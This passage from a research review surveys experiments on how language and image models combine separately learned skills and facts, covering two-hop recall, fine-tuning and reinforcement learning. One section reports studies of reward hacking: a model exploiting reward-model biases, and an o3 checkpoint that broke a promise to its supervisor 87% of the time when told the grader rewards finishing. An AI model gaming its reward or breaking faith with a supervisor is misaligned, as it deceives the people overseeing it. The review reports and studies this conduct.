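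They also built a training set with poor coverage, in which the only small objects were triangles. When they asked for small circles, the model drew small triangles. They then tried to fix this by fine-tuning the model on another kind of picture. Adding large blue triangles did not help. Adding small circles taught the model something, but also overwrote what it had learned about the other pictures.

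### Combinations that ordinary prompts miss

Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, asked whether such a model can become able to produce a combination before it responds correctly to a request for it. They trained on large red, large blue and small red circles and held back small blue ones. With ordinary prompts, some of their five runs reached about 100% accuracy on the small blue circles after roughly 8,000 training steps, while others never reached that level.

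They then tried two other ways to get small blue circles. Because the prompts gave colours as numbers, they could request a stronger blue than any in the training data. Alternatively, they could add the network's internal signal for blue directly. Both methods worked in all five runs from about step 6,000.

The same push did not work earlier in training, when a request for a small blue circle produced something close to one of the model's training pictures. This suggests that the researchers were not simply supplying the missing colour themselves. Park and colleagues also took the part of the finished network that processes prompts and put it into earlier versions of the same network. Ordinary prompts then worked from about the same point in training as the other methods. The model seems to have first learned to vary size and colour separately, and only later to connect an ordinary request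 to that ability.

Vague training prompts widen this gap. Park and colleagues removed the word "red" from some descriptions of red triangles and then asked the model for blue triangles. As they removed the word from more descriptions, the model produced purple triangles and finally red ones, because it had come to treat redness as part of being a triangle. With the word missing from half of the descriptions, ordinary prompts failed in three of five runs even after 2,000 steps, while prompts for an exaggerated blue worked perfectly after about 1,000.

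Park and colleagues found something similar with a model trained on photographs of celebrities. After two million training steps, it still could not draw women with hats when prompted, but the researchers could make it do so by changing its internal signals. An evaluator who relied on ordinary prompts would have concluded that the model could not combine the two concepts.

### A percolation account of sudden gains

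In *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2025) offer a different explanation for sudden gains, based on how training examples connect to one another. They invented a language with 900 entities and 18,000 properties in ten classes. An entity can have any property of its own class, so a man can be tall but a telephone can't walk. The training text included only a fraction of the permitted pairs.

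A small transformer learned the grammar within about 100 training steps. At around 1,000 steps, it suddenly learned which verbs could link which subjects and objects. Its choice of descriptive properties stayed poor until about step 10,000, then improved steadily. Lubana and colleagues estimate that memorizing the pairs in the training text could explain a score of about 15%, or 20% at most. The model reached 30–35%, so it must have accepted some correct pairs that were not in its training text.

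The text can be represented as a graph, with a line between every entity and property that appear together. If men are stoic and tall, and lawyers are stoic, then a path leads from "lawyer" through "stoic" and "man" to "tall", and the model can infer that lawyers may be tall. At first the lines form many small, separate groups. Percolation theory, which physicists use to study how liquid moves through porous rock, predicts that a large connected region appears abruptly once the number of lines passes a threshold, which is around √(E × K) for E entities and K properties.

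If this picture is right, a language with four times as many properties should need twice as much training before the model generalises. Lubana and colleagues varied the number of properties, and the turning points in the model's ability to choose valid descriptions moved as predicted. This tests how the threshold shifts, not its absolute value. The prediction failed on a second task, in which the model had to put scrambled sentences in order. With four times as many properties, the improvement took about eight times as much training, and Lubana and colleagues do not explain why.

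On this account, if no path joins an entity to a property, the model can never infer that they belong together, however long it trains. Skills trained separately on data with nothing in common would therefore remain unconnected.

### An abstract task before language

Most of the models above were trained on all their data mixed together. In *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity*, Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues (2026) trained models in stages to test whether learning an abstract skill first could help with combining facts later. Their abstract task simulates a stack, a memory in which the last item in is the first out. After "push A, push B, pop, push C", for example, the model has to list the items left on the stack, A and C.

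A language model with 135 million parameters (adjustable values) was trained briefly on this, then on 2.69 billion tokens of web text, and was finally fine-tuned on questions that need several facts to answer. The stack data added only about 1% more tokens. The table shows average scores on three sets of questions, where 100 means every answer matched the correct wording.

| Training before the questions | MuSiQue | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA |
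|---|---|---|---|
| Web text only | 38.10 | 41.34 | 50.37 |
| Stack task, then web text | 41.99 | 43.54 | 51.24 |
| Web text, then stack task (best of three settings) | 37.93 | 40.57 | 50.01 |

The gains came from chained questions, where the answer to one step is needed for the next. Models showed no consistent benefit on questions that merge or compare independent facts. This may be because the stack task teaches a model to update a state step by step, but that can't be the full explanation. Shinnick and colleagues also trained models first on a queue, where the first item in is the first out. Although a queue requires much the same bookkeeping as a stack, these models did worse on the questions than models with no abstract training.

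The effect was much larger on an artificial task. The prompt described a loop of ten items in scrambled order, and the model had to say which item lay one to four places further along. After the same fine-tuning, models that had started with the stack task were almost perfect at every distance, while those trained only on language beforehand still made mistakes at four places.

Stack training helped most before the web text, less in the middle of it, and not at all after it. Stack training after the web text, at the same learning rate that had worked before it, cut the MuSiQue score to 23.57, probably because it damaged what the model had learned from the web text.

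Learning one skill made a later combined task easier to learn, but this is not strictly an untrained combination, because the final stage included about 20,000 questions of the kind in the test. The gains on real questions were also modest. In a larger model with 360 million parameters, the score on 2WikiMultihopQA hardly changed, though Shinnick and colleagues pretrained that model only once per condition.

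### From small models to large ones

Okawa and colleagues compare their diffusion models to the mice and fruit flies used in neuroscience, which can suggest a mechanism but can't settle how a human brain works. Kong and colleagues, who also use string functions, see such tasks as a way to isolate causes, not as a replacement for realistic benchmarks. The specific numbers don't transfer to other models. For example, ten extra chains were enough for Ramesh and colleagues' transformer, but nobody can use that number to estimate what a model that learns mathematics and then programming would need.

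The most striking failure occurred in models trained only on single functions, and it may not occur in large language models. Pretraining on ordinary text already gives them some practice at combining skills, and the small experiments can't show how far that practice generalizes.

The string experiments also make it unusually easy to tell which skills are needed, because every function has its own name and the prompt lists the names in the right order. Someone who asks a large model for help with a contract or a broken program doesn't say which skills to use. The model has to work that out, and if it fails, the result could look exactly like a failure to combine skills.

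Some of the findings have also appeared in larger models. Pruthi and colleagues saw the same trends with twelve layers as with three, and again when they fine-tuned Gemma-3-1B, a pretrained model from Google. They also fine-tuned Llama-3-8B to predict the output of short programs. It improved a lot on a function when the training data included other programs that compute the same function, and only slightly otherwise. But with real code they could no longer control the length of the programs or which operations appeared where, and they don't claim that equivalence between programs is the only cause of the improvement.

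Most of these experiments mix their data from the start, so they show little about how a second stage of training affects skills learned in the first. Only two test this. Stack training gave Shinnick and colleagues' language models no benefit when it came late, and Okawa and colleagues' image model lost the concepts it had learned earlier when they tried to teach it small circles.

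## Fine-tuning a language model on one thing, then another

Researchers who fine-tune pretrained language models often use invented material too. They teach a model made-up facts in separate examples and then ask a question that needs two of them. The prompt doesn't repeat either fact, so the model has to rely on what it stored during training.

### Two invented facts

Suppose a model learns from one example that Russ is married to Hay, and from another that Hay was born in a city called Showing. Researchers call "Where was Russ's spouse born?" a two-hop question. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on 693 such pairs of facts, with 30 wordings of each fact. For 450 of the pairs, the training data also contained the two-hop question, answered both directly and with the steps written out,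 so the models had plenty of practice at combining facts. The test used the other 243 pairs.

All four models learned the single facts, and they did well on the new two-hop questions when they could write out the steps ("The person Russ is married to, Hay, was born in Showing"). When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance. For the two open models, the researchers could also check probabilities, and the right answer received about the same probability as an answer taken from a different question.

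Practice did help with written-out answers. When Balesni and colleagues removed the worked examples from Llama's training data, the model recalled single facts as well as before but was much worse at combining them in writing. Practice at answering directly made no difference on new pairs of facts. Ten practice chains were enough for Ramesh and colleagues' small transformer, but that model wrote down every intermediate string, so the string experiments don't show that practice helps a model answer directly.

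*Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* (2024) mathematically proves a simple version of this failure. A model that learns A → B and B → C from separate examples will almost always produce B when given A, but still can't produce C directly from A. The proof doesn't apply if both steps appear in one training example, and Balesni and colleagues found that whether the steps appear together also makes a difference in practice.

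| How the model got the two facts | Accuracy when answering directly |
|---|---|
| Both in fine-tuning, in separate examples | Chance level |
| Both in fine-tuning, in the same document | Above chance |
| Both in the prompt, among ten other pairs | Above chance |
| One in fine-tuning, the other in pretraining | About 20% |

The same-document result may not involve much combining, because a model that often sees "Russ" shortly before "Showing" can learn to link them directly. The last row is better evidence of combining. Here the new facts connected invented people to real things, such as "Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala", and the questions asked for something the model already knew, such as who created Scala. The model recalled over 99% of the new facts and about 65% of the old ones, so the product rule predicts about 64% on the combined questions. The model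 got 20% right, so it was clearly combining facts without writing anything down, but less than a third as often as the rule predicts.

Balesni and colleagues also tested whether the model had stored the facts in the wrong order. As with the string functions, a model that answers in one pass has to look up Russ's spouse in an earlier layer than Hay's birthplace. If facts ended up in random layers and order were the only problem, the model should still answer about half of the questions correctly. They trained the spouse facts into the first twelve or so layers and the birthplace facts into the next twelve, but accuracy stayed at chance. They also tried rewarding the model for representing "Hay" internally when it read "Russ's spouse". It learned to do this for the training questions but not for new ones.

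### Why a model can repeat a fact but not use it

Balesni and colleagues suspect that the problem lies in the linking item, Hay. When the model learns who Russ married, it only has to output "Hay". To look up Hay's birthplace, it has to use Hay as an input, and the internal form that works for output may not work for input.

Later studies support this idea. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) adds training examples that map each linking item to itself, such as answering "Hay" when given "Hay". In artificial tasks, this was enough for models to answer two-hop questions. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) finds the fault in the later layers. The earlier layers form the linking item correctly, but the later ones have mostly learned to turn it into an answer rather than reason further with it. The models combined facts reliably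 when the second step followed the training distribution and always failed when it didn't. A training method that lets the model reuse the same internal machinery for both steps improved the results substantially.

Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, goes further and argues that the ability to reason is intact. In a typical example, a model learns that a person is now a citizen of Japan and must then name her country's head of state. After ordinary fine-tuning, three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters recalled 97–100% of such new facts but correctly answered only about 30% of 213 two-hop questions. Before fine-tuning, they had correctly answered 51–54% of the same questions using the original facts. Many wrong answers were the linking item, such as "Japan".

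Shi then looked at the model's internal state just after it read the phrase for the linking item, such as "the country she is a citizen of". In Qwen2.5-7B, this state was still closer to the old country than to the new one in 62% of the questions. Shi replaced it with the model's state when it reads "Japan" in a neutral sentence, and changed nothing else. Accuracy on a fill-in-the-blank version of the questions had been 21–28%, depending on how the model had learned the fact, and the replacement raised it to about 55%.

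Training can produce the same change. If h is the model's state after the phrase and e is its state after reading the new country's name, Shi adds the penalty

‖h − e‖² / ‖e‖²

to the ordinary training loss, along with a second penalty for disturbing what the model knows about other people. With no two-hop questions in the training data, the three models then answered 62–71% correctly, more than they had managed with their original facts.

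This is strong evidence that the way a model stores a fact matters, but it doesn't overturn the chance-level result. Shi's questions join a new fact to one the model already knew, and Balesni and colleagues also found some success in that case. The method also trains the model on the kind of phrase that the later question will use, so a developer who doesn't know how a fact will be needed would have to guess which kind to train on.

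### Working out a fact that no example states

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) seem at first to report the opposite result. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances between known cities and five places with names like "City 50337". One example gave the distance from City 50337 to Sydney as 16,900 km. No example said that City 50337 was Paris, and all the known cities were at least 2,000 km away, so the model couldn't copy the name of a nearby city. The model named the right city 56% of the time, averaged over ten training runs, without writing out any reasoning. It could also use the answer when asked what people eat in the unknown city, giving the correct food a probability of 57% even when the alternatives came from neighbouring countries.

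Adding up to 200 of the training examples to the prompt worked worse than fine-tuning on them. This suggests the model had probably already identified the city during training, rather than recalling the distances and working it out when asked.

The two experiments differ in what the training rewards. Inferring that City 50337 is Paris helps a model predict thousands of distances, so training pushes it towards that inference. With Russ and Hay, the model can learn each fact perfectly without linking them, and linking them doesn't help it predict either one. The food question also relies on what the model learned about Paris in pretraining, so it resembles the last row of the table more than the first.

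Another of Treutlein and colleagues' tasks is closer to the case of two new facts. They trained GPT-3.5 on the outputs of 19 simple functions, such as x + 14, under meaningless names. The model could often define a function correctly after seeing only single inputs and outputs. For eight of the functions, the training data also included combinations, such as applying one function to the result of another. On chains of the other functions, the model beat the baseline by only 6%, where the baseline is how often it gives the same answer to unrelated prompts. This is a very weak effect, even after training on combinations of the first eight.

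Adding and subtracting functions went better, at 20% above the baseline. This fits Ramesh and colleagues' suspicion that combining in a single pass is hard mainly when one step depends on the other's output. But some of these questions only added a whole number to one function, which is easier anyway.

GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that Treutlein and colleagues gave to both, so larger models may be better at such inferences. The researchers didn't train GPT-4 on the functions because of the cost, so it's unknown whether it would also be better at chaining them.

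### Earlier facts that change later learning

What a model learns in one stage of training can also affect how it uses the data in the next. *Out-of-Context Abduction* gives this interpretation of the results in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023). The 2023 experiment has two separate stages, which makes it one of the clearer tests of sequential training.

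The researchers replaced the names of famous people with aliases, so that "xyz" might stand for Cleopatra. Each definition of an alias carried one of two tags, which were random strings of letters. In the first stage, definitions with the reliable tag agreed with the other training examples. For instance, if one said that xyz was Cleopatra, the answer to "What did xyz do?" was "Queen". Definitions with the unreliable tag disagreed with the examples. The second stage contained only definitions of new aliases, some with each tag. The researchers then asked the model about the new aliases and scored its answers as if every new definition were true.

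The 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model gave more correct answers about aliases that had come with the reliable tag. The difference was small but statistically clear over 20 runs. Nothing in the second stage rewarded the model for treating the tags differently, and it learned to reproduce both sets of definitions equally well. The effect first became noticeable at 1 billion parameters and grew with model size. It also appeared weakly in a small transformer trained from scratch, so it doesn't depend on pretraining.

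Learning to trust one source doesn't fully explain the model's behavior. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues asked it directly for the name behind each alias, a third tag, which the model had never seen before the second stage, led to better results than the reliable tag. They can't explain this difference, which disappeared when they trained on both stages together. Word order also mattered, since the effect appeared in the direct test only when the famous name came last in the definition.

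The direction in which each example pushes the model's weights may explain this effect. After the first stage, learning a definition with the reliable tag pushed the weights in a direction that also helped the model answer questions about that alias. Learning one with the unreliable tag pushed them in a direction that helped less. Krasheninnikov and colleagues measured this difference before training on the new definitions, but they don't know what causes it.

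### Facts about what gets rewarded

Other researchers have combined trained facts with trained behaviour in more realistic settings. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model on documents about biases in reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning. They then trained it to exploit some of these biases, and it also exploited others that were described only in the documents. In the Pangolin experiment, facts alone had rarely been enough to change how a model behaved, but this model had also been trained to act on other facts of the same kind.

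In emergent misalignment, by contrast, training on one narrow task makes a model behave badly in many unrelated situations, with no second skill involved.

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tests whether a trained belief can stop a model from becoming more broadly misaligned when it learns to reward hack, which means earning reward by exploiting flaws in the scoring. The model was first trained on synthetic documents claiming that reward hacking is compatible with good behaviour. It then expressed this belief under direct questioning and in debates, and it described its own hacks more favourably. But the belief didn't prevent the later training from causing broader misalignment. Putting a similar message in the training prompts did work, and the resulting models scored close to models that had never learned to hack. A model can therefore defend a trained belief without that belief shaping what it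 learns next.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, reversed the order and trained the behaviour first. They took two saved versions of OpenAI's o3, from earlier and later in a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. They fine-tuned some copies of each on documents claiming that the grader, the program that scores the model's work, rewards finishing the task, and other copies on documents claiming that it rewards honesty. They then gave each copy a task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

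| Version of o3 | Broke the promise after reading that the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise after reading that it rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Later | 87% | 9% |

The prompt didn't repeat the documents' claims, so the later version must have combined a trained fact with a habit of doing what the grader rewards. Its 87% rate of breaking its promise was about the same before it was trained on any documents, so the documents about finishing the task didn't make it less honest. Training on the documents about honesty did make it much more honest.

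The effect of a fact depended heavily on the earlier training. Højmark and colleagues also tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that someone else had trained to reward hack. Changing its beliefs about the grader shifted its behaviour by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the ordinary model. This is consistent with *Shallow Beliefs*, because acting on a fact is different from having it affect later learning.

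### Practising skills singly and together

For skills, the best evidence on practice comes from the writing experiment by Zhao and colleagues. They had GPT-4 write the training texts and kept only those that got full marks. This left 4,077 texts showing one skill, 6,277 showing two and 3,603 showing three. The single-skill texts covered all 101 skills, but the texts showing two or three skills used only the 53 literary and rhetorical ones.

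The table shows how often the models succeeded in combining the other 48 skills, taking the best of three attempts.

| Model and training texts | Two skills | Three skills | Four skills | Five skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-13B, before training | 28% | 4% | 1% | 0% |
| Single skills only | 43% | 5% | 1% | 0% |
| Singles and pairs | 75% | 25% | 5% | 2% |
| Singles, pairs and triples | 78% | 37% | 9% | 2% |
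| Mistral-7B, before training | 48% | 8% | 1% | 1% |
| Single skills only | 64% | 20% | 5% | 4% |
| Singles, pairs and triples | 86% | 49% | 26% | 13% |

Training on single skills helped the models combine two skills, but it barely helped LLaMA-2 combine more than two. Mistral gained more from it, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that Mistral was already better at combining skills and mainly needed to show each one more clearly.

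Most of LLaMA-2's gain from training on combined texts must have come from getting better at combining skills, rather than from using each skill more reliably. Its score on one skill rose from 87% after single-skill training to 96% after the full training. By the product rule, this should have raised its success with three skills by about a third, but that success rose from 5% to 37%.

Training on texts that combined more skills also helped more than training on a larger number of simpler texts. Across all 101 skills, a LLaMA-2 model trained on about 10,000 texts with one or two skills succeeded on 1% of four-skill requests. Another model, trained on 8,000 texts, some with three skills, succeeded on 11%.

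GPT-4 both wrote the training texts and graded the results, so it might have given higher grades to writing like its own. Zhao and colleagues therefore had Claude 3 Opus grade the models again. Its grades were higher than GPT-4's but showed the same pattern, with LLaMA-2's success rate on three skills from all categories rising from 7% to 57%. They did not repeat the training with different random seeds because of the cost, so small differences in the table may not mean much. They also mixed all the texts together, so the experiment shows that practice at combining skills helps, but not what happens when a model is trained on one skill and then another.

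### Practising a skill as a later step

Yin and colleagues found a way to make skills easier to combine without giving the model any combined problems. A model trained only on single skills always starts its reasoning straight after the question. When two skills are chained, the second has to start after the reasoning for the first, a position the model has never practised. Pruthi and colleagues had found the same weakness in small models, where functions worked poorly in positions they had rarely occupied during training.

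The remedy is to put random letters between the question and the reasoning in some of the training examples. The letters stand in for an earlier step, so the model learns to carry out its skill after unrelated text. A pair of tags marks where the letters begin and end. Yin and colleagues also tried more realistic fillers, but random letters worked best.

The table compares ordinary training with this method on problems that combine two skills, for mixed and merged versions of Qwen2.5-7B.

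| Combined problem | Mixed, ordinary | Mixed, with random letters | Merged, ordinary | Merged, with random letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next letter, then multiplication | 3.6% | 96.3% | 70.4% | 95.4% |
| Joining letters, then next letter | 60.9% | 63.3% | 54.8% | 19.2% |
| Joining letters, then multiplication | 72.1% | 74.3% | 77.0% | 75.4% |

The jump from 3.6% to 96.3% came from writing out the reasoning for both skills. On those problems, the ordinary model always carried out one skill and stopped. With the random letters, it wrote out the reasoning for both 98.9% of the time. The model had evidently known both skills all along, so a test of the combined task alone would have been a badly misleading measure of them.

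The other rows show much smaller gains, and in one case the method seriously hurt performance. The method also does part of the combining for the model. At test time, the researchers insert the tag that starts the second step, and they assume they know how many steps the problem needs. Someone asking the model an ordinary question may not know this.

The method was more useful as a starting point for further training. Yin and colleagues applied rejection fine-tuning to merged Llama 2 models, training each on its own correct attempts at up to 500 combined problems that came with answers but no worked steps. On problems combining next letter and multiplication, the model trained with random letters improved from 16% to 72%. The ordinary model fell from 2% to zero, probably because it had so few correct attempts to train on.

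The gains were also modest outside these artificial tasks. On the MATH benchmark, Qwen2.5-7B scored 42.2% with a few worked examples in the prompt, 44.6% after ordinary training on single mathematical skills, and 46.5% after training with the random letters. On problems that needed five skills, all three scores were between 23% and 24%.

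## Reinforcement learning after the basic skills are learned

The models in the last section mostly learned by imitating worked answers. Reinforcement learning provides no worked answers, so a model must combine two skills by chance before training can reinforce the combination.

### From single functions to chains

The most direct evidence that this can happen comes from the string experiment Yuan and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026. After their model had learned all 25 functions, they split them into two sets. The model practised with functions from one set and was tested on chains of functions from the other, so it knew every function in the test but had never practised chaining any of them.

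One copy of the model trained on single functions with RL, and another trained on chains of two functions, also with RL. A third trained on chains of two with RFT, using its own correct answers as training data over several rounds.

| Practice after learning the functions | Chains of two | Chains of three | Chains of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL on single functions | Below 25% | Near zero | Near zero |
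| RFT on chains of two | 15% | At most 2.6% | – |
| RL on chains of two | 64% | 27% | About 15% |

The first copy scored about 90% on single functions, so the product rule predicts about 81% on chains of two, over three times its actual score. The copy trained on chains of two with RL also improved on longer chains it had never trained on, starting from about 5% on chains of three and 1% on chains of four.

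Yuan and colleagues then had another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, sort the answers to three-function problems by type of mistake. Without RL on chains, the models ignored the chain in more than half of their answers and worked on a single function. In over a third, they misread how the functions were nested. After RL on chains, the model never ignored the chain, and its most common mistake was getting a function wrong. Some of these mistakes probably occurred before RL on chains too, but the sorting counted them only in answers that followed the chain correctly.

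The practice also carried over to Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 95, 14 and 18 can reach 99 with 95 + 18 − 14. Yuan and colleagues taught a model both the string functions and the basics of Countdown, then gave it RL on strings only. Its score on three-number games was 17% before RL and about 20% after RL on single functions. When the RL included chains of two functions, the score rose to 35%. On four-number games, the model whose RL included chains solved about 6%, and the others solved almost none.

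A model that had the same string practice but no Countdown training failed completely. Yuan and colleagues conclude that a model needs a task's basic skills before practice at combining skills can help with that task. That is plausible, but Llama could presumably add and subtract before any of this training, so the failure may be partly due to forgetting or to an answer format the model had never learned.

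### When RL covers only the single skills

The poor result from RL on single functions fits two other studies. In *OMEGA*, Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with RL on 1,000 problems that each needed one of two mathematical skills, then tested it on problems that needed both. They repeated this for five pairs of skills. RL often improved the single skills a lot. For example, accuracy on geometry problems involving rotated polygons rose almost 70 percentage points from 13%. Most gains on the combined problems were around 6 points or less, and there was no gain on problems that combined greatest common divisors with polynomial roots.

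Two pairs did better, with gains of 7.5 and 15 points. When Sun and colleagues replaced one skill in these pairs with a related one, the gain shrank substantially, and replacing both often removed it. They suggest that RL can help a model combine skills that are conceptually close. The skills in their test problems are also harder to combine than string functions, because a model has to fuse two skills rather than chain them.

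He and colleagues found the same weakness in chains of operations. A single-skill problem might be to find the result of one insertion into a list, and a combined problem to find the result of a sequence of insertions and deletions. They trained one copy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on single operations and another on sequences, both at lengths of 5 to 10, and tested them at lengths up to 30.

Training on single operations improved performance on mixed sequences little or not at all, whereas training on sequences improved performance on both. OLMo-3-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same asymmetry. It was largest when the work branched. To build a segment tree, for example, a model has to split a list repeatedly, summarise every part and merge the summaries. Both copies of the model did the individual steps almost perfectly, but as the trees grew, the copy trained on single steps soon scored nearly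 zero on whole trees. The copy trained on whole trees did much better, though its score also declined sharply.

He and colleagues trained for only 30 steps, so longer training on single operations might have helped more. But Yuan and colleagues' model had reached 90% on single functions and still couldn't chain them well.

### Compounding errors and unfamiliar situations

He and colleagues explain the asymmetry with a limit on how often a combined task can fail:

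P(failure) ≤ C × ε.

Here ε is the model's error rate on single-skill problems like those in its training. C compares how often each situation comes up during a combined task with how often it came up in single-skill training. C is large if some situation is common in the combined task but was rare in training.

If a task has ten steps, a model has ε = 1%, and every situation is as common in the task as in training, then C is 10 and the model fails the task at most 10% of the time. This is simple error compounding, and the product rule gives nearly the same figure (1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%).

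Now suppose that every combined task includes one situation that made up only 1% of the training, such as a deletion from a tree that an insertion has just rearranged. C is then at least 100, and the limit rises to 100%. The model could have made all its training errors in that situation, and so could score 99% on single-skill problems but fail every combined task. He and colleagues call this coverage shift. It resembles Pruthi and colleagues' finding that small models did badly when a function appeared in a position where it had been rare in training.

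Branching adds another difficulty because several steps can be ready at the same time, and the model must choose which to do next. Single-skill problems never require this choice, so a perfect score on them doesn't guarantee that the model can make it well.

Success on sequences can also carry over to single-skill problems, because the first step of a sequence is itself a single-skill problem. If a mistake in that step always makes the final answer wrong, a model that gets sequences right must also get their first steps right. It then does well on any single-skill problem that resembles one of those first steps.

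The formula describes the worst case, so it shows how a model can score well on single skills and still fail on combined tasks, but it does not prove that this happened in a particular model. He and colleagues do report that the model trained on single operations gained almost nothing on sequences with many switches between insertion and deletion, where coverage shift should matter.

They also ran a small test on function calling, where a model turns a request into commands for other software. Training on requests that need one call transferred poorly to requests that need several, while the reverse worked well. Many of the multi-call requests just repeat the same kind of call, such as looking up the weather in several cities, so the test is better evidence about doing several things at once than about passing results from one step to the next.

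Training on sequences brought only modest gains on harder tasks that needed a new skill, such as sorting points in two dimensions instead of one. When a model already has the skills, it helps to include combined problems in the RL data. *Composition-RL* (2026) builds such problems by joining existing ones whose answers a program can check.

### Why RL needs an occasional success

Adding combined problems helps only if the model sometimes solves one. Most of these studies use an RL method called GRPO or a close variant of it. For each problem, the model writes a group of attempts, and each correct attempt scores 1 and each incorrect one 0. The method then computes

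advantage = (score − group average) / standard deviation of the group.

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. With one success in eight attempts, the success has an advantage of about 2.65 and each failure about −0.38. If all eight attempts fail, every score equals the average, so the model learns nothing about how to solve the problem. Yuan and colleagues dropped groups from training if every attempt failed or every attempt succeeded.

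The pass@k formula also gives the chance that a group contains at least one success. The table uses group sizes of 5 (He and colleagues), 8 (*Select and Improve*) and 16 (Yuan and colleagues).

| Success rate per attempt | 5 attempts | 8 attempts | 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 5% | 8% | 15% |
| 10% | 41% | 57% | 81% |

With 1,024 training problems and eight attempts at each, a model with a 0.1% success rate would produce about eight useful groups in one pass through the data. At 10%, it would produce over 580. A small difference in starting ability can therefore determine whether RL works.

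These figures assume that all problems are equally hard. If a model always solves a few problems and never solves the rest, its average success rate may look adequate, but the groups will contain almost nothing to learn from.

### The conflicting result on chained algebra

In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman say their results are in tension with those of Yuan and colleagues. The three researchers replaced the numbers 0 to 10 with arbitrary symbols and taught Qwen2.5-1.5B to calculate with them. In some problems the model had to calculate the result of several operations, and in others it had to find an unknown starting number. Chained problems used the answer to one part as an input to the next.

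RL on problems with three to five parts improved chaining only if the earlier SFT had included some two-part chains. Without practice on shorter chains, the model may have solved the RL problems too rarely to learn from them.

However, each answer was one of only 11 symbols, so a model that guesses will be right about 9% of the time, and a group of eight guesses will include a correct one 53% of the time. RL would then often have rewarded correct answers that came from worthless reasoning.

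Another experiment in the paper suggests that for RL to help, a model needs successes that come from a method worth repeating, not from lucky guesses. Krishnamurthy and colleagues taught some models only to work backwards from a result, which suits problems with an unknown starting number but not problems that ask for the result. On long problems that ask for the result, these models scored 11.9% before RL and 11.6% after it. Models taught only to work forwards went from 10.7% to 11.0% on those with an unknown starting number. All four scores are close to the 9% expected from guessing.

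*Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (Ma and Anand, 2026) reports a similar failure. The models write programs that transform coloured grids, using 119 basic operations. After SFT on single operations only, RL produced no programs that correctly combined two operations. The evidence is preliminary because Ma and Anand have published conference slides but not yet a paper or code.

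In their other runs, models trained with SFT on single operations or on randomly chosen two-step programs solved at most 2.2% of two-step tasks when given 64 attempts at each. If all the tasks were equally hard, about 0.03% of attempts would succeed, and only about 3 in 1,000 groups of eight attempts would contain a success.

### Shortcuts built from known steps

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, show how a model can learn through RL to solve problems that it almost never solves at first. They trained a small transformer from scratch on an invented system of 20 symbols. Each symbol can expand into certain strings, and each of those strings can contract back into its symbol. For example, if "ae" contracts to "c" and "bc" contracts to "a", then "bae" becomes "bc" and then "a".

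In pretraining, the model saw long series of single expansions and contractions. In the RL stage, it had to contract a long string to one particular symbol within 256 tokens. The step-by-step solution fitted within this limit only on the easiest of five levels. On the other four, the model needed shortcuts that pretraining had not included, such as going straight from "bae" to "a" or doing two separate contractions in one line.

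Abdulsalam and colleagues gave the pretrained model 1,024 attempts at each of 16 problems per level. From the easiest level to the hardest, it solved 10, 3, 1, 0 and 0 of the 16 problems. After RL, it could solve problems on the two hardest levels within 16 attempts.

The reward didn't require the individual steps to be valid, so the model could have succeeded by inventing false contractions. Abdulsalam and colleagues checked every step and found that the trained model relied more and more on valid shortcuts. At first, it succeeded mainly by getting better at single contractions. Shortcuts that replaced a series of steps overtook single contractions after about 12,500 rounds of training, and by the end most of the shortcuts it used had already appeared at earlier checkpoints. The 1,024-attempt test counted solved problems rather than shortcuts, so the pretrained model may have written an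 occasional valid shortcut in a failed attempt.

The mix of problems probably made this possible. In RL training, 60% of the problems were at the easiest level, where the pretrained model already had some success, and none were at the two hardest. The model could first strengthen the basic steps and then learn shortcuts on moderately hard problems.

Pretraining also mattered, because RL never reliably produced shortcuts when the pretraining data rarely showed several contractions in a row. Abdulsalam and colleagues also tried pretraining with as many contractions overall as in a more successful run, but fewer in succession, and this did little better. The model seems to have needed experience of carrying one step into the next, much as the algebra model needed two-part chains.

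In this invented system, each shortcut is a fixed string, so the model could have memorised the shortcuts one by one as they earned rewards. Abdulsalam and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which Qwen3-4B simplified logical circuits. They gave the logical operations meaningless names and used SFT to teach the model to remove one operation at a time. It then solved 39 of 40 circuits that fitted within the length limit, but few of the longer ones, even with 1,024 attempts.

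After RL, the model solved 27 of 40 circuits within 16 attempts at the easiest of four difficulty levels, and 20, 6 and 4 of 40 at the progressively harder ones. Every solution used at least one valid shortcut. The variable names changed from problem to problem, so the model couldn't have memorised whole strings. It also learned to reduce "X or (Y xor Y)" to X, which holds because "Y xor Y" is always false. Its training had never demonstrated or required this shortcut, but the model applied it correctly in 7 of 9 circuits.

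This is good evidence that the model learned something general, though perhaps not from RL alone. Qwen3-4B's pretraining data probably included many explanations of Boolean logic, and the model may have learned which familiar operations the meaningless names stood for.

### Can the results be reconciled?

Much of the apparent conflict disappears when the results are sorted by what the models practised during RL.

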